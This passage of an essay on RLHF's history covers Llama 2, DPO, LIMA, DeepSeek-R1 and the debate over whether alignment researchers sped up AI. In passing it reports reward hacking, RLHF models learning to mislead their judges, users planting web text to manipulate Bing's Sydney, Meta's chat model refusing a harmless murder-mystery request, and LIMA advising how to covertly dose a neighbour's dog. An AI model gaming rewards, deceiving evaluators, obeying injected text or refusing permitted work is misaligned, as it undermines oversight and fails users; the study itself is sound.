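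OpenAI may also have had a competitive motive. According to a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, it released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch its own assistant. The participants' accounts reported by Heaven don't mention this, though it is compatible with wanting feedback from users. If the rumour did matter, alignment researchers at Anthropic hastened ChatGPT's release merely by having built a similar system, which they had so far chosen not to release.

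Ngo thinks that by this point the safety motive no longer made any practical difference, and that a far-sighted person trying only to make AI more capable would have done much the same work as in OpenAI's RLHF papers. This fairly describes much of the engineering, and it fits ChatGPT better than it fits the earlier experiments on excessive optimisation. But being far-sighted was a large part of the achievement. In 2021 and 2022, Google had the models, the raters and the commercial incentive, yet it chose to train LaMDA without reinforcement learning.

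## 2023 to 2025: RLHF becomes routine engineering

ChatGPT's success gave every other developer of language models a reason to learn how OpenAI had trained it, and the main papers on the method were public. Over the next two years, teams with no particular interest in the dangers of advanced AI took up RLHF. They simplified it and ran it on more data, and some concluded that an assistant needed much less of it than people had assumed.

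### Meta's change of mind

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for research and commercial use. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that some public base models already matched GPT-3, but none could replace a product like ChatGPT, because companies had tuned those products heavily and often disclosed little about how. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, had expected engineers to give AI systems a trainable objective in the normal course of their work.

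The team began with supervised fine-tuning. It set aside millions of examples from public collections because fewer but better examples from its own contractors gave notably better results. It stopped collecting these after 27,540. The researchers then compared 180 of the contractors' answers with answers from the fine-tuned model. The model's answers were often just as good, so the team shifted its effort from writing examples to comparing answers.

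Touvron and colleagues at Meta recall that many of them initially preferred supervised annotation, which gives a model more information per example. Reinforcement learning was known for being unstable, and to language researchers it seemed "a somewhat shadowy field". They concluded that it was highly effective, especially given its cost. Their reasons largely match those that Stiennon and colleagues gave in 2020 for preferring comparisons to imitation. They add that a model trained by imitation can't get better than the best contractors who write its examples, and that people are more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them.

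Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than InstructGPT's rankings could have yielded. The contractors wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better or hardly better at all. Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. It used InstructGPT's loss with one addition, a margin m that was larger when the contractor had seen a bigger difference:

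loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the chosen response's reward is higher by 1 and there is no margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1 (an invented value), the loss is 0.69, the same as for a tie with no margin, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. The finished helpfulness model agreed with the contractors on 81% of the pairs they had called significantly different, but on only 55% of those they could hardly tell apart.

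Meta collected new comparisons every week and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. In the earlier rounds, the largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model learned to imitate it. The team added proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm OpenAI had used, only late in the project. So for most of its development, Llama 2's chat model counts as a product of RLHF only under the broader definition.

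The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems because it had learned only from the second version's answers. The team fixed this by bringing back the best answers from all earlier rounds. By then the model already beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and harmlessness according to Meta's own reward models. Because those reward models had guided its training, the researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it chose the final version over ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human raters favored Meta's model by a smaller margin. On about 4,000 prompts, none about coding or reasoning, they preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the rest ties.

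Meta had a strong commercial reason to use whatever worked, and ChatGPT had already shown that RLHF did. Many of Meta's researchers still leaned towards imitation, which suggests that RLHF was not an obvious choice for people who built language models. But they did not need a theory of advanced AI to change their minds. They saw that their model wrote as well as the people they paid to write examples for it, and any company that kept buying such examples would eventually have noticed the same thing.

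### Direct preference optimisation

Even after the recipe was published, reinforcement learning remained the hardest part to get right. It requires running several large models at once, and the language model must keep writing new responses for the reward model to score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that developers could skip this stage by using a method from Stanford University, usually called DPO.

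DPO starts from the formula for a model trained to perfection under the drift penalty:

π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

πref is the starting model, π* is the perfectly trained one, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

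r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / πref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

In the earlier example of the plain and the odd answer, an extra point of reward at β = 0.2 multiplied the odd answer's relative chances by about 148. This equation reverses that calculation, so a 148-fold rise in relative chances implies that the rewards differed by 0.2 × log(148), or about 1 point.

The unknown Z(x) is still in the equation, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a comparison. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, and Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a prediction of people's choices that contains no separate reward at all, only the probabilities that two language models give to the two responses. The language model can therefore train on the comparisons directly, with the loss

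loss = −log σ( β log[ πθ(yw|x) / πref(yw|x) ] − β log[ πθ(yl|x) / πref(yl|x) ] )

where πθ is the model in training, yw the response the person chose and yl the one they rejected.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves the probability of the rejected one, so that the ratio of the first to the second grows fourfold. With β at 0.5, the model in effect assigns a 67% probability to the person's choice, and the loss falls to 0.41. With β at 0.1, the same change gives only 53%, and the ratio would have to grow by a factor of 1,024 to reach 67%. A low β therefore lets the model move much further from its starting point, as a weak drift penalty does in ordinary RLHF.

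Each pair also affects training more when the model ranks its two responses in the wrong order. The pair gets a weight of 0.73 if the rejected response's implied reward is 1 higher than the preferred response's, and 0.27 if it is 1 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could produce degenerate text.

DPO needs a fixed set of comparisons, the model being trained and a frozen copy of the starting model. It is similar enough to supervised fine-tuning that a group able to do one could probably do the other. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with much simpler implementation and more stable training. Groups still have to obtain comparisons, but by 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had published large sets of them, and Rafailov and colleagues used both.

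On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's output better than the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimisation. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue is weaker because the researchers could not get a publicly available RLHF model to outperform the base model from which they had trained their own, so they used another method as a stand-in. They also tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters. They did not claim to have solved excessive optimisation, and wondered whether a slight decline late in one of their training runs was a case of it.

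DPO is good evidence that people outside the original teams could improve the method considerably. It gave developers a better way to reach the same goal OpenAI's researchers had used since 2019, which was to satisfy people's comparisons without drifting too far from the starting model. DPO's inventors started from RLHF and simplified it, although in principle somebody who had never heard of reinforcement learning could have written down DPO's loss straight from the Bradley–Terry formula.

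### How little an assistant needs

Others asked whether preference training was necessary. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from predicting text, and later training teaches it only which style and format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough for that later training.

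"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) reports fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 example prompts and responses. Three quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, filtered or picked by hand for quality. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves in a consistent, helpful tone, and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They trained the model without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants.

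| Compared with | LIMA's answer equal or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |

These percentages include ties, so people preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. The win over DaVinci003 is the most striking result, but the two assistants had different base models, and Zhou and colleagues did not train a version of LIMA with RLHF. The comparison shows that a good base model with 1,000 examples can beat an older product, but not what RLHF would have added to the same model.

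In a test with a smaller model, using sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference to quality, but filtering out poor answers did. Meta's Llama 2 team, which worked at the same company as many of LIMA's researchers, reported a similar experience with supervised examples but went on to collect 1.4 million comparisons.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) went further in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* and did no training. They first measured how much post-training had changed a model. The smallest Llama 2 chat model answered 1,000 requests, and at each token they checked what the base model would have written next. The base model's first choice was the same token 78% of the time, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three 92% of the time. Most of the differences were in words that set the tone, such as "Hello" and "However", or that begin a refusal,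 such as "sorry" and "cannot".

This measure makes post-training look more superficial than it is, because the base model was given everything the chat model had written so far. If the chat model opens its reply to a dangerous request with "I cannot", the base model may well predict nearly every word that follows. The measure would then count only one or two tokens as changed by training, even though the user gets a refusal instead of instructions. Lin and colleagues found that the differences were concentrated near the beginning of the response.

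Their second experiment is more persuasive. They gave base models a prompt of about 670 words that described a helpful and responsible assistant and included three sample exchanges. In one, the assistant politely refused to help torture a friend who had stolen money. Askell and colleagues had tried the same approach in 2021, with a much longer prompt of 14 conversations and weaker base models. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity and three other qualities, and ChatGPT scored their safety.

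| | Plain prompt | Three examples | Official RLHF version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, average | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 7B, safety | 1.57 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B, average | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Llama 2 70B, safety | 1.50 | 4.96 | 5.00 |

The large base model with three examples slightly outscored the version Meta had trained with supervised examples and those comparisons, partly because Meta's version was too cautious. For instance, it refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

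### Where the cheap methods fell short

LIMA had only 13 training examples of harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues gave it 30 sensitive prompts, and it responded safely to 80%, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It could refuse an openly bad request, such as one for a celebrity's address. But when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food without being noticed, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. The smaller Llama model with three examples had a similar weakness. Using eight examples instead of three raised its safety score to 4.97 but lowered its helpfulness from 4.22 to 4.08.

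Long conversations were also a problem, but one that took less work to fix. LIMA was trained on single questions and answers, and in six out of ten live conversations it stopped following the user's instructions within three exchanges. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues to the training data, failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Prompting also worked less well beyond the first exchange. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports that the three-example prompt was competitive on the first question of a standard test but significantly worse on the follow-up. Even on the first question, it matched the official assistants for only two of the base models tested, both of which Lin and colleagues had used.

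The hypothesis also seems to hold better for style than for ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that when models were fine-tuned on tasks such as mathematics, their style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while their reasoning kept improving with more. The paper warned that asking people which answer they prefer can hide this difference. Lin and colleagues likewise said that mathematics, coding and software agents might still need proper training.

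These results weaken the claim that chatbots would have been impossible without RLHF. A company in 2023 could have built a usable one with a strong base model, a few hundred well-chosen answers and some sample conversations. It would have been less polished than the leading products and easier to provoke into bad behaviour, which is roughly what the comparisons with GPT-4 and Claude suggest. But the researchers already knew what a good assistant sounded like. Lin and colleagues showed that the style was easy to copy once somebody had found it. They modelled their sample answers on ChatGPT and GPT-4, including the habit of answering in lists, which they thought came from human feedback.

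### Rewards that a computer can check

The next large change came from reinforcement learning that relied much less on human judgment. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model, starting with an experimental version called R1-Zero.

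R1-Zero began as a base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning. For each mathematics problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if not. For programming problems, it ran the model's code on tests. A second reward, with the same weight, rewarded the model for following the required answer format. Nothing rewarded any particular way of reasoning, but the model learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try alternatives. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

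The algorithm was a simplified relative of proximal policy optimisation. The older algorithm usually relies on an extra network, about as large as the language model, to estimate how well a response is likely to turn out. DeepSeek instead had the model answer each question 16 times and compared the answers with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

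If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87. Rare successes on hard problems therefore get more weight, and the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right.

DeepSeek kept the older algorithm's limit on how much a single update can change the model. It also kept the drift penalty, but at a very low strength, and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps so that the model could change a lot over a full run. It dropped the reward model for these tasks. Guo and colleagues say they did this because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training and take a lot of computation to keep retraining. Stiennon and colleagues had demonstrated the same vulnerability to reward hacking five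 years earlier. A program that checks a number is much harder to exploit than a network that predicts what people will like, but it works only where there is an answer to check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it found their correctness hard to determine.

### What preference data was still for

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed English with Chinese, was hard to read, and did poorly on ordinary requests such as writing. To turn it into a product, DeepSeek restored most of the steps it had skipped. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable solutions, repeated the reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning. The researchers said their motive for the readable solutions was mainly "product-driven". Users liked reasoning written in the first person, and the researchers admitted that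 this style might make people trust the model too much.

The last stage returned to reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek's earlier model V3, rather than human raters, judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. The team also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing responses so that the reward model would not learn to score answers higher just for being long. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

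| | R1-Zero | Before the last stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| General requests (ArenaHard) | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

Preference training thus seems to have improved R1's handling of open-ended requests more than its ability to solve problems, as it did for InstructGPT. The size of the gain is less certain, partly because the last stage also included more training on checkable problems. Both tests of general requests use a language model as the judge, and V3 had judged the training pairs using the prompt format of one of them, ArenaHard. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write answers that such judges score highly.

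DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In R1-Zero, the training on checkable answers had run for more than 10,000 steps. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), preference rewards became usable only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. Guo and colleagues call scaling up reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks, such as writing, that have no reliable reward.

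Preference data was the main ingredient of post-training in 2022 but later became one of several, and models increasingly supplied the preferences. Lambert's 2026 textbook still describes RLHF as one component of a much more extensive post-training process. Companies still need some way to train for qualities that no program can check, including many that make an assistant pleasant and safe to use.

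### Building on published work

By 2025, nobody needed an alignment team to run or improve RLHF. Meta's researchers noticed the bad rhymes and DeepSeek's noticed the mixed languages, and both fixed these faults because they made their products worse. The sceptics had predicted this, at least for faults that people can see by reading the output.

It is much weaker evidence that such teams would have invented the method. Meta took its loss from InstructGPT and its reinforcement learning scheme from Stiennon and colleagues, and it used comparisons from OpenAI and Anthropic to start training its reward models while it collected its own comparisons. Stanford's researchers tested DPO on comparisons from the same two companies. Even R1-Zero, which learned from no written demonstrations, did not start entirely from scratch. DeepSeek noticed that web pages in its base model's training data included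 many answers written by OpenAI's models, and said the base model might have learned from them indirectly.

It takes far less conviction to copy a method that visibly works than to develop one that might fail. Meta's researchers could read how OpenAI had used people's comparisons of answers, and could try the result in ChatGPT. Even so, many of them at first preferred to pay people to write more answers.

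## 2023 to 2026: would RLHF have arrived without alignment researchers?

In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. Some people who worried about advanced AI had come to think RLHF did harm, because it made language models more profitable and so drew more money into AI. Christiano answered that RLHF had made little difference to profits so far and that somebody else would have developed it anyway, but he still thought his work on it had been worth doing.

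He argued that imitation worked nearly as well and that cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but he also thought that the more it mattered, the more certain it was that other developers would have come up with it. "RLHF was definitely going to be done sooner or later," he wrote in the discussion that followed. He thought others would have done it once it became commercially important, and his team had done it before then.

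Christiano saw two advantages in going first. Researchers could start sooner on debate and the other methods meant to follow RLHF, and they could influence which technique the industry adopted. He wanted a clean one with a reward that developers could change, instead of a collection of improvised fixes.

He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against new ones. He thought that if models stayed awkward to use, people would underestimate them for longer, then catch up quickly once they noticed. People in the field call this stored-up progress an "overhang".

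Writing soon after ChatGPT's release, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found all this hard to believe. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he doubted that others were about to develop it. He said no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half since GPT-3, though nearly two and a half years had passed. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

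The first claim is too strong. Christiano pointed out that the underlying model improved a good deal between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and ChatGPT also had conversational training data. The second claim holds up better. DeepMind had used RLHF for Sparrow by then, but Geoffrey Irving led that project after leaving OpenAI, so Habryka could have excluded it for the same reason he excluded Anthropic. Google had ratings of LaMDA's replies but hadn't used them for reinforcement learning.

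Christiano's best candidate for someone who would have developed RLHF without alignment researchers was John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Christiano thought GPT-3's success would have drawn Schulman to language models even without earlier work on RLHF, and that Schulman would then have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety. He thought Schulman might even have decided not to work on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

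Schulman's case is good evidence that RLHF didn't depend on Christiano personally, but weak evidence about whether it would have arrived without alignment researchers, because Schulman had written an AI safety paper with Christiano and worked at the same company. Habryka said he would give more weight to RLHF teams at organisations with no such connection to Christiano. The first prominent one was Meta's, which adopted RLHF when it was already public and famous.

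### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

If imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, chatbots would have arrived only slightly later without RLHF. OpenAI had happened to release two models that seemed to provide a test of this. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, and it trained text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano said the head-to-head comparisons he had seen suggested that text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

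He therefore attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to other causes. It was an assistant anyone could talk to, whereas OpenAI had offered the earlier models mostly to developers. It was also easy to try, and most people were astonished when they used it because they hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had about the same effect.

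A commenter who had tried both kinds of model disagreed. They thought text-davinci-002 did poorly in small Turing tests they had run, but found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it came out. Another user noticed that ChatGPT kept track of a conversation for longer. One informal experiment suggested that it could take in 8,192 tokens at once, an improvement unrelated to RLHF. These impressions compare the older model with a finished product that differed from it in several ways.

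Even the comparison between 002 and 003 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so 003 may have had better data, and perhaps a different base model. That would make RLHF look more useful than it was.

Comparing 002 with 003 also has a problem in the opposite direction. Commenters who had read OpenAI's documentation reported that 002 was trained partly on model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, which already counts as RLHF under the broader definition. The comparison can therefore show at most what a reward model and reinforcement learning add to a simpler use of human ratings. It can't show how a company would have fared if nobody had thought of training on human ratings, though Google's work on LaMDA suggests that somebody would have.

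Outsiders often didn't know how OpenAI had trained a given model. In the same discussion, one critic of RLHF cited a study of how it made models' answers less varied. Another commenter pointed out that the study was about 002, which had never been through reinforcement learning, so any damage came from imitation training.

Another suggestion from the comments was that average quality is the wrong measure, because imitation and RLHF might usually produce about equally good answers but differ in how often they produce terrible ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public has to care a lot about terrible answers.

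### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, soon became notorious for hostile and unstable replies. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka thought this settled much of the argument. If the guess was right, Microsoft had spent a few months on the next best method and produced something he called "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix the problem.

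Richard Ngo uses Sydney in the same way in *What just happened?*, but he states as fact that Microsoft didn't use RLHF, which was only Branwen's guess in the 2023 discussion. Sydney's behaviour doesn't confirm that guess, because Schulman later recalled that an early GPT-4 was sometimes unhinged even after OpenAI had applied the methods it used for its instruction-following models.

If Microsoft did rely on imitation, it may have done so badly. One commenter noticed that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, unlike text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which OpenAI and Google had trained without reinforcement learning. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but was sceptical. He offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more catastrophically than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone.

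Unlike ChatGPT at the time, Sydney also read search results before replying, and some users exploited this by putting text on the web for it to find. The tests that people had used to compare the two davinci models involved no searching and usually no attempt to cause trouble. Branwen thought people could learn very little from such tests about how a chatbot would handle hostile users. His point makes Sydney a weaker comparison with ChatGPT, but it also weakens Christiano's evidence that RLHF had only a modest effect.

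Character.AI, another popular chatbot, offered some evidence for the opposite view. It lets people talk to invented characters, and it seemed to depend mainly on prompts and on fine-tuning with role-play dialogue, though outsiders again couldn't rule out that the company had also used RLHF. Its users wanted entertainment, so accuracy and predictability mattered less than they did for a search engine.

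Neither natural experiment is strong evidence on its own, but both are consistent with later tests, in which cheap methods such as LIMA's handled ordinary requests well and malicious ones badly. Whether imitation worked "nearly as well" therefore depends on what the model is used for.

Without RLHF, a programmer using one of OpenAI's models for a fixed task might hardly have noticed the difference, but a company offering a chatbot to millions of strangers probably would have.

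### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Habryka and Christiano also tried to estimate ChatGPT's impact. Habryka guessed that its release raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano at first thought the $10 billion figure was unreasonable.

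Much of this disagreement disappeared when Habryka explained what he was counting. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. ChatGPT's $10 billion is 2–5% of that, a share Christiano was happy to accept. Another commenter thought the total was too high. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, and each employee cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the large companies spent $50 billion together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives $150 billion, which raises ChatGPT's share to nearly 7%.

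Christiano had also objected that if GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and every other plausible cause each got credit on this scale, the total would far exceed the amount by which investment could have varied. He later noted that the arithmetic is more forgiving. Independent causes partly cancel out, so it is their squares that add up. A hundred causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical swing of

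√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

and not $1,000 billion. There is room for many causes as large as Habryka's.

Estimating how much time the extra spending saved was harder. If AI progress were proportional to spending, 2–5% more money for one year would save about one to two and a half weeks. Christiano guessed that a one-year increase would save less than a week and a more general increase would save one to two weeks. Including other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed highly capable AI by one to four weeks.

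Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed much more directly at advanced AI than most AI investment, and so counted for three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. He attributed the rest to investment attracting further investment, and to a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

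That last effect also worried Habryka because he expected regulation to become much harder with Google and Microsoft both committed to AI. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors can't.

Christiano gave a low estimate mainly because ChatGPT had revealed abilities that already existed and that people would soon have noticed anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. On this view, ChatGPT moved some investment forward by a few months. Habryka's estimate makes more sense if those months started a race that wouldn't otherwise have begun in the same way.

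These figures are easy to confuse with Christiano's estimate of his own influence. In a footnote he added later, he made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period. The guess covers his part in training early language models as well as RLHF. For scale, 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

| Estimate by | What would have been missing | AI would have arrived later by |
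|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The investment that followed ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| A commenter on *What just happened?* | The whole AI safety community | At most 24–48 months |

The last estimate is so much larger because the safety community also helped found the leading labs and scale up their models. None of the four estimates isolates the effect of RLHF. Habryka's figures, taken at face value, give 4–8 weeks (half of 8–16), assuming nobody else would have supplied RLHF in time for a similar product. All of these are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, and Christiano and Habryka both said how uncertain they were.

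### Credit and blame

The people who give alignment researchers the most credit for RLHF are often those who wish the field had left it alone. Habryka thinks these researchers made a large difference and regrets it, and Ngo's view is closer to his than to Christiano's. Christiano, who helped invent modern RLHF, defends the work but thinks it made only a small difference, and says others would have managed without him.

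Habryka makes the best case that RLHF was irreplaceable, but he also thinks it accelerated a dangerous race, which makes it an awkward example for anyone who wants to show what alignment research can achieve. Sceptics can cite Christiano's view that developers would have built RLHF once they needed it, although he never said the same of the harder methods he hoped would follow.

One critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that the first argument would equally imply that scaling up language models did nothing to speed up AI, because somebody was bound to do it eventually. He answered the second by saying that harmful side effects have to be weighed against the benefits, and that almost everything has some.

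Whether getting RLHF sooner helped depends on how much sooner it also brought dangerous AI. Suppose alignment researchers made RLHF arrive two years early, and this made dangerous AI arrive one month early. They would have had an extra 23 months to study models trained with RLHF before dangerous AI arrived. If dangerous AI also came two years early, they would have had no extra time with RLHF and two years less for everything else. A commenter on *What just happened?* thinks that commercially useful safety work is usually like the second case, and that researchers should leave it to companies and work on problems that companies have no reason to solve.

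Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks is much closer to the first case than the second. Even if he is right about the acceleration, a lead of a year or two could have justified it, provided that researchers used the lead well. Christiano weakened this defense by conceding that the methods meant to follow RLHF had needed much larger models than he expected. He said the argument he found most compelling against the value of his work was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches that worked with smaller models.

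He could still point to some benefits. Without a working version of RLHF, researchers who warned about its failures could not have demonstrated them, and most people would have had little reason to listen. Models trained with RLHF can also learn to mislead the people judging them, one of the failures alignment researchers most wanted to study.

### Ngo's charge and Marks's reply

Ngo published his essay in August 2026, when the companies founded or staffed by alignment researchers had led the field for years. He criticizes people who set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities for doing a great deal to advance capabilities, and for being too good at finding reasons why this was fine. His view that a far-sighted capabilities researcher would have done much the same RLHF work is part of this criticism. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

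His best argument is against the claim that "someone else will do it". In 2022 the main people who might have released a chatbot like ChatGPT before OpenAI were at Anthropic and DeepMind, where alignment researchers had also led that work. Each group could truthfully say that its own restraint would achieve little while the others carried on, but that doesn't mean restraint by all three would have achieved little. This is a serious problem for Christiano's estimate of a few days, which assumes that only one person is absent and his colleagues are still there.

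Ngo also attacks the argument about overhangs. He says people in the field used it to justify speeding up whichever part of AI they were working on, by assuming that something else would stay scarce and limit progress later. The last candidate for that scarce resource was computer chips, but many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself rapidly through better software alone. A defender of the argument replied in the comments that chips would still matter, because if that process starts sooner, it will have fewer chips to run on and will go more slowly.

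Some of Ngo's evidence is weaker. Besides Sydney, he relies on the InstructGPT result in which people preferred a small model to one a hundred times larger, but he misreads it as a comparison between RLHF and imitation. A commenter raised a different doubt, that the small model had been trained to please the labellers. Ngo agreed that allowing for this might bring the hundredfold advantage "a long way down", but said his main concern was that Christiano's defence hadn't discussed the result. He also noted that the original version of the defence never mentioned ChatGPT, which is a fair criticism of an essay published in January 2023 on the commercial importance of RLHF.

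Another reply in the comments better answers the charge that the work was indistinguishable from capabilities research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has criticised most of the field, had liked OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries because the team had realised the method would break down under too much optimisation and had then measured how much it could take. He called this "unprecedented back then". Ngo said it was surprising and useful evidence that might move him slightly towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

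Ngo had wondered why people who wanted to study debate spent their time on RLHF. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, answered that scientists need to understand the simple method first. Otherwise, if a model trained through debate gave better answers, they could not tell whether the debate had helped or the model had just learned from the human judgments that came with it.

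Marks agreed that alignment research had often made AI more profitable, and thought this was unavoidable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. He objected that Ngo had counted the downsides and assumed the benefits were close to nothing. He thought current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly refrain from it. They also write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor, and they are useful for tasks whose results no program can check.

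These advantages are real, but not all of them come from RLHF. Marks himself thinks they are due in large part to developers building AI out of language models. A model trained on human writing, for instance, fairly naturally produces readable reasoning. RLHF deserves more credit for usefulness on tasks that no program can check, because companies still rely on preference data for those tasks.

Ngo replied that weighing the benefits as Marks wanted would mean judging what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can do reliably. He thought most of what had gone better than expected was luck. Another commenter objected that to discredit a whole approach for the harm it had done, Ngo needed some idea of how large the harm was. Ngo answered that his case was based on the quality of people's reasoning. He proposed that the community treat appeals to such hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisation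 unless the person making them had shown a lot of integrity.

That rule would weaken Ngo's argument too. A far-sighted researcher who cares only about capabilities is also imaginary, and people can easily picture one who does whatever suits their argument. Marks made a more important concession. He wrote that when safety researchers do alignment work on commercial models, companies could often have assigned people with no particular interest in safety instead. This applies to 2026, when every large developer knew the techniques, but less to 2019, when companies would first have had to decide that such work was worth anyone's time.

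### A history without the safety movement

In 2025 David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, wrote a story about a world without the AI safety movement. In it, Yudkowsky never influences anyone, nobody takes human-level AI seriously outside science fiction, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Manheim was responding to people who blame the movement for starting the race to build AI. He thought they were assuming that, without it, the world would have had more time and just as much concern for safety.

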